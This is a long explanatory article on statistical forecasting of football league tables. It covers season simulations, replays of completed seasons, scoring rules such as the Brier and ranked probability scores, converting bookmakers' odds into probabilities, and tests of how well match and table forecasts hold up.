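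A given lead in expected points makes a club more likely to finish ahead when fewer matches remain. In the same forecast, Chelsea led Tottenham by 5.6 expected points and had a 92.5 per cent chance of the Premier League title. In August, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points for each club, the same lead would put Chelsea above Tottenham in about 65 per cent of simulated seasons.

A club's most likely place can also mislead because its probability may be low. In the Ligue 1 forecast of Van Eetvelde and colleagues, Reims's most likely places were sixth and seventh, at 15 per cent each, while their expected place was 8.17. The clubs' most likely places also did not form a valid table, since Metz and Brest were both 15th, Dijon and Saint-Étienne were both 17th, and nobody was 16th.

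To estimate the probability of an outcome involving two clubs, such as Rennes finishing above Lille or two particular clubs both going down, the program has to save every simulated table and count the seasons in which that outcome happens. The grid of rank probabilities is not enough because it gives each club's chances separately. For example, Marseille had a 77 per cent chance of finishing second and Rennes 12 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 9 per cent chance that both finish second, which is impossible unless clubs can share a place.

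Saved seasons can also be grouped by the result of a single match to measure how much that match matters. Pitcan did this for Fiorentina, who were 16th in Serie A on 1 March 2026 with 24 points and 12 matches left. Fiorentina stayed up in 98.7 per cent of the simulated seasons in which they won at Lecce and 91.4 per cent of those in which they lost there. For the home match against Inter, the eventual champions, the figures were 98.8 and 95.5 per cent. The Lecce match mattered more than twice as much, partly because Lecce were also competing to stay up and would gain the points Fiorentina lost. Pitcan suggests that it is therefore less risky to rest a tired first-choice player against Inter.

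That advice relies on a plug-in forecast, in which the result at Lecce carries no information about Fiorentina's other matches. With posterior draws, Fiorentina's sampled strength tends to be higher in the simulated seasons where they win at Lecce, so they also do better elsewhere. With the illustrative figures above, seasons with a win at Lecce would average about 0.4 more points from the other 11 matches than seasons with a defeat. Someone updating a forecast after the match should include this difference, because a win is evidence that the club is good, but a manager deciding whom to rest should ignore it, because fielding a stronger team at Lecce does not make the club stronger in later matches. To answer the manager's question, the program can set the Lecce result by hand and simulate the other matches with the same posterior draws.

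### What a displayed zero means

*Making Predictions* gives 18 of the 20 Premier League clubs a title chance of 0.0 per cent. A figure like this can mean three things. The club may have won the title in too few simulated seasons to show after rounding. It may have won in none of them, although it could still win the actual title. Or there may be too few points left for it to win.

If an event never occurs in *N* independent simulated seasons, its probability under the model could be as high as about 3/*N* at 95 per cent confidence, or 0.03 per cent for 10,000 seasons. Before the 2015/16 season, bookmakers offered odds of 5,000 to 1 against Leicester, who went on to win the Premier League. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would be missing from 82 per cent of runs of 1,000 simulated seasons and from 14 per cent of runs of 10,000.

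*League Table Predictor* marks these cases separately. It shows "<1%" for a very small estimated chance, including rare finishes for which it has found an example. It shows "<<1%" if the finish never occurred in the simulations and the site has found no set of results that would produce it. Only a dash means that the finish is impossible, because the site's checks on possible points totals have ruled it out. The other small figures depend on the model as well as the number of simulations, and they will tend to be too small in a plug-in forecast made in August.

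## Replaying completed seasons

One way to examine a goal model is to fit it to a finished season, reset every club to zero points and simulate all the matches. The simulations show how differently the season could have gone if every club had been as good as its results suggest. They also show whether the model produces tables that look like real ones.

### The 1995/96 Premier League

Lee replayed the 1995/96 Premier League season 1,000 times from a single set of estimated strengths. The table shows 11 of the 20 clubs. The standard deviation measures how much a club's total varied between simulated seasons.

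| Club | Actual points | Expected points | Standard deviation | Share of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 82 | 75.7 | 7.1 | .38 |
| Newcastle | 78 | 70.7 | 7.8 | .16 |
| Liverpool | 71 | 74.9 | 7.5 | .33 |
| Arsenal | 63 | 63.8 | 7.7 | .03 |
| Aston Villa | 63 | 63.7 | 7.4 | .03 |
| Blackburn | 61 | 61.2 | 7.4 | .03 |
| Everton | 61 | 64.9 | 7.5 | .04 |
| Tottenham | 61 | 60.2 | 7.5 | .01 |
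| Nottingham Forest | 58 | 50.0 | 7.4 | .00 |
| Queens Park Rangers | 33 | 39.9 | 7.3 | .00 |
| Bolton | 29 | 33.9 | 7.2 | .00 |

Lee concluded that United had been a little lucky, and that Liverpool were better than Newcastle despite finishing seven points behind them. This is because Liverpool scored 70 goals and conceded 34, almost the same as United's 73 and 35, while Newcastle scored 66 and conceded 37.

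United's extra six points are not unusual for a champion, because the club that finishes top has usually had some luck. By a rough calculation from these figures, the winner of a simulated season would average about 81 points, whichever club it was, which is close to United's 82.

### How much of a table is luck

The online mathematics magazine Plus, in *Understanding uncertainty* (2008), estimated the share of luck without fitting any strengths. It imagined a league of 20 identical clubs in which 48 per cent of matches are home wins, 26 per cent draws and 26 per cent away wins, in line with past records. A club in this league averages 1.70 points from a home match, with a variance of 1.69, and 1.04 points from an away match, with a variance of 1.52. Over 19 matches of each kind, the variance of its total is

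$$19 \times (1.69 + 1.52) \approx 61$$

The actual points totals in the 2006/07 Premier League had a variance of 238.7. Luck alone would give a variance of 61, so it accounted for roughly a quarter of the total, and differences between the clubs accounted for the rest. In standard deviations, luck alone would give about 8 points, compared with about 15 in the real table.

In the 1995/96 season, the actual totals had a variance of 218, and the variances in Lee's replay average 55, which is again a quarter. His figure is lower than 61 because a match between unequal clubs is more predictable than one between identical clubs.

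Luck accounts for a smaller share of the variance in points in a more unequal league. In the 2005/06 Serie A that variance was 352. If luck contributed about as much variance as in England, it made up only a sixth of the total.

Luck accounts for a quarter of the variance, which is enough to make the order of neighbouring clubs very unreliable. If luck gives each club's total a standard deviation of 7.4 points, the gap between two clubs has a standard deviation of about 10 points. In 1995/96 only 13 points separated fourth place from eleventh.

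*Plus* also simulated the "true" ranking for 2006/07, the order the clubs would settle into if the season went on for ever. Manchester United, the champions, had a 53 per cent chance of being the best team, and Chelsea 31 per cent. Among the relegated clubs, Watford had a 77 per cent chance of belonging in the bottom three, Charlton 47 per cent and Sheffield United 30 per cent. Wigan and Fulham, who survived, had 28 per cent each. Only goal difference separated Sheffield United from Wigan in the table, so their similar probabilities are unsurprising.

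### Checking the spread of points

A posterior predictive check uses replays to test the model itself. The modeller picks a feature of the real table, such as the standard deviation of the points totals, and calculates it for every simulated season. If hardly any simulated seasons have a value as extreme as the real one, the model does not reproduce that feature well. Unlike Lee's replay, these replays use a new posterior draw of the parameters for each season.

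In Baio and Blangiardo's simulation of the 2005/06 Serie A, the clubs' median totals have a standard deviation of 12.7 points, against 18.8 in the real table. This comparison is too harsh a test of the model, because a median averages out the luck in a club's results, while the real table includes the luck of a full season.

The real season should be compared with single simulated seasons. By a rough calculation, adding back luck and the uncertainty about team strengths raises the standard deviation to about 16, and perhaps one simulated season in 20 would be as spread out as the real one. This is mild evidence of a fault, and it agrees with Baio and Blangiardo's conclusion that a single common prior shrinks team strengths too much.

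The points totals can also be used to check the number of draws, because each draw lowers the league's total by one point. The Serie A medians add up to 1,047 points, which implies about 93 draws, but the real season had 108. Lee's expected totals also imply 93, against 98 in the real season. The number of draws varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 8, so neither shortfall is conclusive, but the Italian one is large enough to suggest that the model predicted too few draws.

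Karlis and Ntzoufras rebuilt the 2006/07 Premier League table from posterior draws of a Skellam model. The model produces the goal difference in each match, not the score, so the replay can check points and goal difference but not goals scored. This kind of check is now routine, and the footBayes package can both run posterior predictive checks and reconstruct a final table.

Baio and Blangiardo also plotted each club's cumulative points week by week alongside the model's predictions, because a final total can hide a change in strength during the season. They judged the results reasonable but thought the fit could improve.

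Such a plot might reveal a run like Arsenal's in 1997/98. According to the Premier League's *1997/98 Season Review*, Arsenal took 45 of a possible 51 points between 26 December and 3 May. Their goals over the whole season suggest a strength of about two points a match. If that strength had stayed constant, their expected total from those 17 matches would have been 34 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. Their actual total was more than two standard deviations higher, which hints that they improved at Christmas. But this run was picked out because it was so good, and at least one of 20 clubs is likely to have a surprising run by chance.

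Cumulative plots also make a model look better tested than it is. If a club is six points ahead of its prediction in October, that gap carries over into later weeks unless new results change it, so the 38 weekly comparisons amount to far fewer than 38 independent tests.

### Why close agreement is not forecasting skill

A replay predicts results that the modeller has already used to estimate the strengths. In a Poisson model like Lee's, maximum likelihood makes each club's expected goals for and against over the season equal to the real totals. United scored 73 goals, so they average 73 in the replays. The simulated table can differ from the real one only because of how those goals are spread across matches.

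The replay of 1995/96 matches the actual points totals more closely than any forecast made before the season could, because the estimates already reflect much of that season's luck. Clubs' actual and expected points differ by a root mean square of 4.2, although luck alone gives each club's total a standard deviation of about 7.4. Even in a perfect pre-season forecast, about six of the 20 clubs would miss their expected totals by more than one standard deviation. In the replay, only Nottingham Forest did.

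A hierarchical prior weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. In Baio and Blangiardo's simulations, Juventus scored 67 goals instead of their actual 71, and Treviso 29 instead of 24. Both totals moved towards the average but still depended mostly on each club's own results.

*Bayesian models for prediction of the set-difference in volleyball* checks the fit of its models by regenerating the whole Greek league season. It tests prediction separately, by fitting the models to the first half of the season alone and forecasting the second.

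Leicester's title in 2015/16 shows how much a replay can differ from a forecast. NTNU's *TMA4315 Generalized Linear Models Assignment 2* (2016), a university exercise based on Lee's article, has students replay that season 1,000 times and discuss how likely Leicester were to become champions. The model gives each club a single strength. Over a full set of fixtures, these strengths rank the clubs by goal difference, so Tottenham come first with +34 and Leicester second with +32.

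Leicester would win the league in about a quarter of these replays, by a rough calculation, yet bookmakers had offered 5,000 to 1 against them before the season. The figures differ because the replays assume Leicester were as good as their results that year, and in August hardly anyone had reason to think so.

### Did the champions deserve to win?

Lee accepts that in one sense United obviously deserved the 1995/96 title, because they played every other team twice and collected the most points. He suggests that in another sense, the club that deserves the title is the one with the highest probability of winning it. He compares this to roulette, where a gambler who wins one bet has not shown that the odds favour gamblers, because only the long-run probability can show that. United also deserved the title in this second sense, with .38 of the simulated titles, more than any other club.

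The figure of .38 is the share of replayed titles that United win, not the probability that they were the best team. Lee's fixed estimates make United the best team in every replay, so the other clubs win their 62 per cent of the titles through luck. The probability that United really were the best depends on the uncertainty in the estimates, which the replay ignores. A rough calculation puts the chance that they were stronger than Liverpool at only about 54 per cent, so the replay barely supports United's claim.

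Rue and Salvesen (2000), in *Prediction and Retrospective Analysis of Soccer Matches in a League*, re-examined the final ranking of the 1997/98 Premier League season with a model in which team strengths change over time. Arsenal won the league with 78 points, scoring 68 goals and conceding 33, while Manchester United came second with 77 points, scoring 73 and conceding 26 (Sports Mole, *Premier League 1997-98 Overview*). In a rough Poisson calculation with fixed strengths, those goals would normally earn United about eight more points than Arsenal, and United would finish above Arsenal in roughly three-quarters of replays.

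Similarly, Juventus finished the 2005/06 Serie A season three points ahead of Milan, but Milan had the better goal difference and a higher median points total in the simulations (79 to Juventus's 76).

Arsenal and Juventus may still have deserved to finish first, because goals may not fully measure how good a team is. Lee warns that a model based on scores may overrate teams that run up big wins against weak opponents, and underrate those that turn defensive once they lead. A 1–0 win earns as many points as a 4–0 win, so a club that is good at protecting narrow leads will collect more points than its goals suggest, and the difference will appear as luck in the model. One season is not enough to separate this skill from luck, but beating expected points year after year would be good evidence of it.

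Lee also notes that the model does not account for injuries, transfers or suspensions. A club that lost its best striker for two months may have been the strongest when everyone was fit, but the replay uses its average strength over the season. Running more simulations would not help decide whether that average is the right basis for judging who deserved the title.

Plus avoids the problem of big wins by using only points. But its method can hardly ever favour another club over the champions, because the club with the most points also has the highest estimated quality. It can show that the champions' lead is too small to be sure they were the best, as with United's 53 per cent. Showing that the runners-up were probably better requires a model that uses something besides points, such as goals.

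## Match forecasts compared with bookmakers' odds

Forecasting matches before they are played is a fairer test of a model than simulating a season used to fit it, and bookmakers' odds provide another forecast of every match for comparison. Comparing them requires converting the odds into probabilities and scoring both sets of probabilities, and statisticians disagree about how to do each.

### The Brier score and the ranked probability score

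The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the three probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = (p_H - o_H)^2 + (p_D - o_D)^2 + (p_A - o_A)^2$$

The *p*s are the forecast probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, and each *o* is 1 if the corresponding result occurred and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain of a wrong result scores 2. Giving every result a probability of one third always scores 0.667.

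The ranked probability score (RPS) puts the results in order and compares cumulative probabilities:

$$\text{RPS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_H - o_H)^2 + (p_H + p_D - o_H - o_D)^2\right]$$

Lee's model gave Manchester United a 53 per cent chance of beating Arsenal at home, with 27 per cent for a draw and 20 per cent for an Arsenal win. If United win, the Brier score is 0.47² + 0.27² + 0.20², or 0.334, and the RPS is half of 0.47² + 0.20², or 0.130. The table gives both scores for all three results, along with the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. Lower values are better for every score.

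| Result | Brier score | RPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United win | 0.334 | 0.130 | 0.635 |
| Draw | 0.854 | 0.160 | 1.309 |
| Arsenal win | 0.994 | 0.460 | 1.609 |

If the match is drawn, this forecast's Brier score is almost as bad as if Arsenal had won, but its ranked probability score (RPS) is only slightly worse than if United had won.

Even excellent forecasts have high Brier scores. A forecaster who knew that 53, 27 and 20 per cent were the exact probabilities would still have an expected score of 0.606 on this match. The expected score is lower for one-sided matches, so a score means little unless it is compared with another forecast's score on the same matches. MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

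### Should a near miss earn credit?

In 2012 Constantinou and Fenton argued, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, that a score for match forecasts should treat a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is, because a home team leading by one goal is one goal away from a draw and two away from defeat. They recommended the ranked probability score (RPS), which then became the most popular score for football forecasts.

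Constantinou and Fenton's most disputed example is a match that ends in a home win. One forecast gave 57, 33 and 10 per cent to the home win, draw and away win, and another gave 60, 20 and 20. They prefer the first, which has the better RPS (0.097 against 0.100) even though it gave the home win a lower probability. The second has better Brier and log scores.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result cannot show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities, and that it is more useful to compare how quickly each score identifies the better forecaster over many matches. Wheatcroft derived probabilities from the odds on 39,343 matches, treated them as true and simulated results from them. One simulated forecaster always knew the true probabilities and another was always somewhat wrong. The log score identified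 the perfect forecaster most often. When the other forecaster's errors were small, the Brier score came second and the RPS last.

MacKay objects to the Brier score for a similar reason. If a team wins, a forecast of 50, 30 and 20 per cent gets a better Brier score (0.38) than one of 55, 45 and 0 (0.405), because the Brier score also depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability between the other two results. The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual result.

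Wheatcroft's case against using the RPS to choose between match forecasts is fairly convincing, although the experiment always included a perfect forecaster and real models are all imperfect. For league tables, there is an argument for the RPS, because it measures errors in the quantities that determine expected points. The home team's expected points are 3*p*_H + *p*_D, which equals 2*p*_H + (*p*_H + *p*_D), and the two cumulative probabilities in the RPS are *p*_H and *p*_H + *p*_D.

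The choice among the three scores seldom matters in practice. Ridall and colleagues found that the scores agreed closely on football forecasts. All three are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

### From odds to implied probabilities

Decimal odds give the payout for each pound staked, including the stake. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.80 on a home win, 3.60 on a draw and 4.75 on an away win. A bet at 1.80 breaks even if the home team wins 1/1.80, or 55.6 per cent, of the time. The break-even figures for the draw and the away win are 27.8 and 21.1 per cent. The three add up to 104.4 per cent, and the extra 4.4 percentage points are the bookmaker's margin.

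The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide each figure by 1.044, which gives implied probabilities of 53.2, 26.6 and 20.2 per cent. This usually overstates outsiders' chances slightly, because bookmakers tend to shorten the odds on outsiders more than on favourites.

Shin's method corrects for this by assuming that a share *z* of the money comes from insiders who already know the result. If π is the inverse of the odds on a result and Π is the sum of the three inverses, the implied probability is

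$$p = \frac{\sqrt{z^2 + 4(1-z)\,\pi^2/\Pi} - z}{2(1-z)}$$

where *z* takes the value that makes the three probabilities add up to 1. In the example *z* is 0.022, and the probabilities become 53.9, 26.4 and 19.7 per cent. The favourite gains 0.7 percentage points compared with basic normalisation. Pitcan applied the method to 17,479 sets of odds and found a median *z* of 0.017.

Shin's method may not be the best available way to convert odds into probabilities. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) proposes another and finds that it beats Shin's for most of the five bookmakers in a collection of 90,014 matches.

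The comparison also depends on when the researcher records the odds. Closing odds, the last ones before kick-off, reflect the line-ups and all the money bet so far, so they are harder to beat than odds from earlier in the week.

### Early betting profits and ten matches in 2009

Dixon and Coles reported in 1997 that betting on their model's forecasts gave a positive return. Rue and Salvesen placed 64 bets on matches in the English second tier, won 27 of them and made a profit of 54 per cent. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that return would be about 20 percentage points with equal stakes, and probably more with the unequal stakes they used. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the profit. But the odds came from a single bookmaker (based in Antigua, according to the later forecasting paper *pi-football*), and bookmakers have since adopted similar models.

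In May 2009 David Spiegelhalter and Yin-Lam Ng forecast the last ten matches of the Premier League season for the BBC radio programme *More or Less*. As they report in Plus, they used a bivariate Poisson model and got nine of the ten results right. Mark Lawrenson, the BBC's football expert, got seven.

Nine correct results out of ten is more than even a perfect model would usually get, because the most likely result of a typical match has a probability of only about 55 per cent. A forecaster with that success rate would get nine or more right about 2 per cent of the time, and seven or more 27 per cent of the time. A forecaster with a 50 per cent success rate would get nine or more right about 1 per cent of the time, so this result is only about twice as likely for the better forecaster. Spiegelhalter and Ng admit to some luck. They had announced the most likely score of each match, which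 for Blackburn against West Bromwich was 1–1, although a draw was not the most likely result. The match did end in a draw, 0–0.

Hull against Manchester United is the most informative of the ten matches. The model gave Hull a 9 per cent chance of winning, while the odds of 2 to 1 against implied about 33 per cent before the bookmaker's margin is removed. The model did not include the facts that Hull needed points to avoid relegation and that United, who had already won the title, were likely to rest players. United won, but this is only weak evidence that 9 per cent was the better figure. The probability that Hull would fail to win was 91 per cent under the model and about 67 per cent under the odds, a ratio of less than 1.4.

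Spiegelhalter and Ng warned readers not to use such models to look for good bets, because they were very unlikely to outperform the odds.

### Longer tests against the odds

Ridall and colleagues compared ten models with bookmakers' average odds over 14 Premier League seasons, from 2010/11 to 2023/24. None forecast better than the odds. By a rough calculation from their season totals, the best, a Bayesian model with changing team strengths, had a ranked probability score (RPS) about 0.0035 per match worse than the odds. Four goal models that give older matches less weight were about 0.0045 worse, and two models that use only wins, draws and defeats were about 0.006 worse.

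The four down-weighted models had almost identical scores, although they use different distributions for goals, including the independent Poisson, the bivariate Poisson and the Dixon–Coles correction. Using goals instead of only match results made a much larger difference. This agrees with a comparison of ten models that Ley and co-authors published in 2019, in which, according to Macrì-Demartino and colleagues, the Poisson models forecast better than those based only on results.

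Macrì-Demartino and colleagues tested their forecasts on the second halves of the 2023/24 and 2024/25 seasons in three leagues. The table shows average Brier scores for the best model with an older dynamic prior, the best model with their adaptive prior, and the average of the bookmakers' implied probabilities.

| League and season | Older prior | Adaptive prior | Bookmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga 2023/24 | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.580 |
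| Premier League 2023/24 | 0.544 | 0.540 | 0.513 |
| La Liga 2023/24 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.572 |
| Bundesliga 2024/25 | 0.629 | 0.627 | 0.621 |
| Premier League 2024/25 | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| La Liga 2024/25 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.555 |

The adaptive prior improves the score by 0.003 on average, but the bookmakers' score is better still by 0.015, about five times as much. Choosing the best of five goal distributions after seeing the results also makes the models look slightly better than they are.

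The bookmakers had more information than the models. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues fitted each model once, at mid-season, and used it for every match until May. A bookmaker setting odds in April had seen three more months of results and knew about injuries and line-ups. The test therefore exaggerates the bookmakers' advantage in modelling, but it is still relevant because a season simulation also has to forecast months ahead.

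Macrì-Demartino and colleagues also tested the final round of 2024/25, where the models had lower, and so better, Brier scores than the odds in two of the three leagues. The models scored 0.549 against 0.634 for the odds in the Bundesliga and 0.537 against 0.605 in the Premier League, but 0.482 against 0.439 in La Liga. The researchers suggest that the market's advantage can reverse in very unpredictable conditions.

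Luck is a simpler explanation, since a final round has only nine or ten matches. Judging by the variation in Pitcan's data, the difference in average Brier score over ten matches has a standard error of about 0.04. Over all 29 matches, the models' average score was better by 0.035, with a standard error of about 0.02. These figures don't allow for the choice of the best model in each league.

Pitcan's test has a more closely matched model and market. It covers 2,660 Serie A games from 2019/20 to 2025/26, refits a Dixon–Coles model that down-weights older games every fortnight, and uses closing odds where possible.

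| Forecast | RPS | Brier score | Most likely result correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 0.1905 | 0.5717 | 54.8 |
| Dixon–Coles model | 0.1972 | 0.5862 | 53.4 |
| Past frequency of each result | 0.2318 | 0.6574 | 40.6 |

The odds gave better forecasts than the model in all seven seasons, and the 95 per cent range for the average difference in ranked probability score (RPS) was 0.0046 to 0.0088. The model's improvement over a forecast that ignores which teams are playing was 84 per cent as large as the odds' improvement.

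A model that loses to the odds could still contain something they lack. To check, Pitcan combined the two forecasts with a weight *w* on the model:

$$p \propto p_{\text{odds}}^{\,1-w}\; p_{\text{model}}^{\,w}$$

When the goal model was combined with the bookmakers' odds, its best weight was zero, so including it at all made the forecasts worse. A second model, based on shots on target, had a best weight of 0.35 when combined with the goal model but zero when combined with the odds. The odds apparently already reflected the information in both goals and shots.

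The model's probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated. When it gave home teams a 60 per cent chance of winning, they won about 60 per cent of the time. The bookmakers' odds did better because they separated likely winners from likely losers more sharply, although the home-win probabilities they implied were, if anything, slightly too low. A season simulation needs well-calibrated probabilities, so Pitcan's model is still usable for one.

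Claims that a model beat the bookmakers' odds should be checked for leaked results. Independent auditors of Pitcan's code deliberately introduced a one-line error in the cut-off date, which gave the model results it was supposed to forecast. The model's ranked probability score (RPS) improved by 0.0123, more than enough to beat the bookmakers' odds.

More general forecasting systems have not clearly beaten closing odds either. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven language models on 104 matches, using forecasts made two hours before kick-off. The best model had a Brier score of 0.497, against 0.498 for the odds, and none had a reliable advantage over the odds.

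### Using the odds as data

If the odds contain more information than past scores, a goal model can use them. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, by Egidi, Pauli and Torelli, finds the scoring rates that would produce the bookmaker's probabilities, then averages them with the model's rates from past results. The example odds above imply probabilities close to those for United against Arsenal, so they correspond to rates of about 1.44 and 0.76.

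The paper's two equations match the probabilities of "home win or draw" and "away win". These probabilities always add up to 1, so the second equation repeats the first, and together they cannot determine two rates. Matching the home win and the draw separately avoids this problem.

Egidi and colleagues fitted the model to nine seasons in four leagues and tested it on 2016/17. They measured accuracy by the average probability given to the actual results, where higher is better:

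| League | Model with odds | Odds, Shin's method | Odds, basic normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.407 |
| Premier League | 0.435 | 0.452 | 0.448 |
| La Liga | 0.455 | 0.458 | 0.455 |
| Serie A | 0.443 | 0.455 | 0.451 |

The combined model did worse than Shin's probabilities in every league, which suggests that adding past results to the odds lost information. However, the measure is not a proper score, because it rewards exaggeration. A forecast of 53, 27 and 20 per cent averages 0.39 if those are the true probabilities, while a forecast that the home win is certain averages 0.53. Some of the odds' advantage may therefore come from being sharper. Even so, the table does not support the idea that the combined model improves on the odds.

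### Better scores and profitable bets

Egidi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "beating the bookmakers": having better probabilities, and making money. Neither guarantees the other.

The expected profit on a one-pound bet, in pounds, is the true probability multiplied by the odds, minus one. At odds of 1.80, a bet on the home team is profitable on average only if the team has more than a 55.6 per cent chance of winning, although the implied probability is 53.2 per cent once the bookmaker's margin is removed. If the true probability is 54.5 per cent and a model forecasts it exactly, the model is more accurate than the odds, but the bet still loses about 2 per cent on average.

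*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) proves mathematically that a model less accurate than the market can still make money if its errors differ from the market's. Suppose the market's probabilities are typically off by three percentage points and a model's by six, and the errors are independent. The market's error then accounts for, on average, a fifth of any gap between them (9 divided by 9 + 36, from the squared errors). If the odds imply 53.2 per cent and the model gives 68.2, the best estimate of the true probability is 56.2. A bettor who waits for disagreements this large would make an average profit of about 1 per cent at odds of 1.80.

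Pitcan's weight of zero suggests that when an ordinary goal model disagrees with closing odds in Serie A, the difference provides no usable information about errors in the odds.

Some researchers do report profits. In *Bayesian hierarchical models for analyzing and forecasting football results*, Marchese, Brutti and Gubbiotti (2016) describe a substantial positive return against average odds in Serie A in 2013/14 and 2014/15. Both seasons fall within the period for which Pitcan estimated a weight of zero. Average odds may be easier to beat than closing odds, and two seasons are a short test. If a bettor places 380 bets at fair odds of 3.0, the return has a standard error of about 7 per cent of the stakes, so one profitable season is weak evidence that a model can beat the odds.

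Egidi and colleagues also report high returns in all four leagues, but describe them as expected profits. If they calculated these from the model's own probabilities, the profits come from the model's disagreement with the odds, not from match results. For example, if a model gives a team a 60 per cent chance of winning at odds of 1.80, the calculated expected profit is 8 per cent, whether or not the 60 per cent is accurate.

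### From errors in matches to errors in points

A model error that barely affects the accuracy scores of match forecasts can still noticeably change a club's forecast points total. Suppose a model sets one average club's attack strength too high by 0.1. In an even match, this raises the club's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points and worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.002. The club plays in a tenth of the league's matches, so the league-wide average worsens by 0.0002, too little to show in scores printed to three decimals. But the error recurs in all 38 of the club's matches and adds about 3.5 points to its expected total, nearly as much as the lead Sky gave Arsenal over Manchester City.

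For the same reason, how far a model trails the odds in match forecasts does not determine how much worse its league table will be. If the closing odds in Pitcan's test were exactly right, the Brier gap of 0.0145 would mean that the model's estimate of the home team's chance of winning was typically off by about ten percentage points, or a quarter of a league point per match. Errors that varied independently from match to match would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 1.5 points in a club's season total. If they all favoured the same club, they would add up to about nine points.

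The odds' advantage probably reflects both single-match and lasting errors in the model. A one-match suspension affects only that match, and a forecaster in August could not have known about it anyway. After a summer signing or a change of manager, a model that uses only past scores can overrate or underrate a club for months.

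## Past seasons stopped part-way and forecast to the end

A researcher can test table forecasts directly by taking a completed season, hiding every result after a chosen date, forecasting the final table from the results up to then and comparing it with the real one. This can expose errors that barely show in tests of match forecasts. The researcher may use only information available on the chosen date, and should have settled the model's details using other seasons.

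### Coverage

A forecast might give a club an 80 per cent chance of finishing with between 45 and 66 points. About one in five such ranges should miss the club's actual total. Coverage is the share of a forecast's ranges that contain the true outcome. If 80 per cent ranges contain only 60 per cent of outcomes, the forecast is overconfident, and if they contain 95 per cent, its ranges are too wide.

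Because finishing places are whole numbers, a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of being right can have a much higher one. In the Ligue 1 forecast of Van Eetvelde and colleagues, Marseille had a 77 per cent chance of finishing second, so the narrowest range with at least a 50 per cent chance was second place alone. A fair test compares how often the ranges contain the true finishing place with the probability the forecast gave those ranges, not with the nominal 50 per cent.

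Lau and Gandy ran this test on their Poisson model. They started with the Premier League results from 2005/06 to 2007/08 and added the next five seasons a week at a time. Before adding each of the 178 weekly batches, they calculated a 50 per cent and a 95 per cent range for every club's final place.

| Nominal range (%) | Forecast probability inside the ranges (%) | True final places inside the ranges (%) |
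|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| 95 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

The agreement is close, but the 178 batches are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. With 20 clubs, they contain 3,560 ranges of each kind, but these are forecasts of only 100 final places, 20 in each of five seasons. When a club finishes unexpectedly high or low, its ranges from September, October and November are all likely to miss. The wider ranges missed about 25 times, and two clubs whose ranges each missed for a dozen weeks could account for nearly all of those misses.

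The coverage of the narrower ranges fell short by 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The standard error is about 4 points if each club's ranges in a season count as one observation. This is more realistic than treating all 3,560 ranges as independent, which would give a standard error of 0.7 points and make the shortfall a sign of overconfidence. The test can therefore rule out gross overconfidence, but not an error of a few points. It also pools all stages of the season, so ranges that were too narrow in August could have gone unnoticed among easier forecasts in April.

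### The rank probability score for a whole table

A useful forecast has to distinguish between clubs as well as have good coverage, because good coverage is possible without any knowledge of football. If a forecaster gives every club in a 20-club league an 80 per cent range of first to 16th, exactly 16 clubs will finish within it every season, which is perfect coverage.

The tournament rank probability score measures both qualities at once. It extends the ranked probability score (RPS) from the three results of a match to all the places in a table. For *T* clubs and *R* places, Ekstrøm and colleagues define it as

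$$\text{TRPS} = \frac{1}{T(R-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(X_{rt} - O_{rt}\right)^2$$

Here $X_{rt}$ is the forecast probability that club *t* finishes in place *r* or higher, and $O_{rt}$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0.

The model gave Marseille, for example, a 77 per cent chance of finishing second or higher, 95 per cent of third or higher and 100 per cent of fourth or higher. If they had finished second, the squared errors would have been 0.23² and 0.05². Dividing their sum by the 19 cut-offs in a 20-club league gives a contribution of 0.003. The contribution would have been 0.031 for third place and 0.079 for fourth, so the penalty grows with the distance from the forecast.

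A log score would not make this distinction, because it depends only on the probability given to the exact place. Ekstrøm and colleagues illustrate this with four teams. One forecast gives the top two teams a 75 per cent chance of finishing in the expected order and a 25 per cent chance of swapping places, and does the same for the bottom two. If both pairs swap, this forecast gets no better a log score than one that gives every team an equal chance of every place. Its rank probability score is better, at 0.188 against 0.208 (lower is better), because it put the right two teams in the top half.

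In a 20-club league, a flat forecast always scores 0.175. Ekstrøm and colleagues simulated leagues to see how much better a forecast could be. In leagues of 16 teams that played each other twice, a forecaster who knew every team's true strength scored 0.064 on average. One who knew the order of the strengths, but predicted it as the final table with certainty, scored 0.094.

By a rough calculation, luck accounts for 15 per cent of the variance in final totals in these simulated leagues, compared with about a quarter in the Premier League. Even a perfect forecast of a Premier League season would therefore probably score somewhat worse than 0.064. The score also varies by chance between simulated seasons, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so it is only useful for comparing forecasts of the same seasons.

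The formula gives every cut-off equal weight, so the boundary between 11th and 12th counts as much as the title. Ekstrøm and colleagues also give a weighted version for forecasters who care mostly about the top or bottom of the table.

### Four English divisions, 2016/17 to 2025/26

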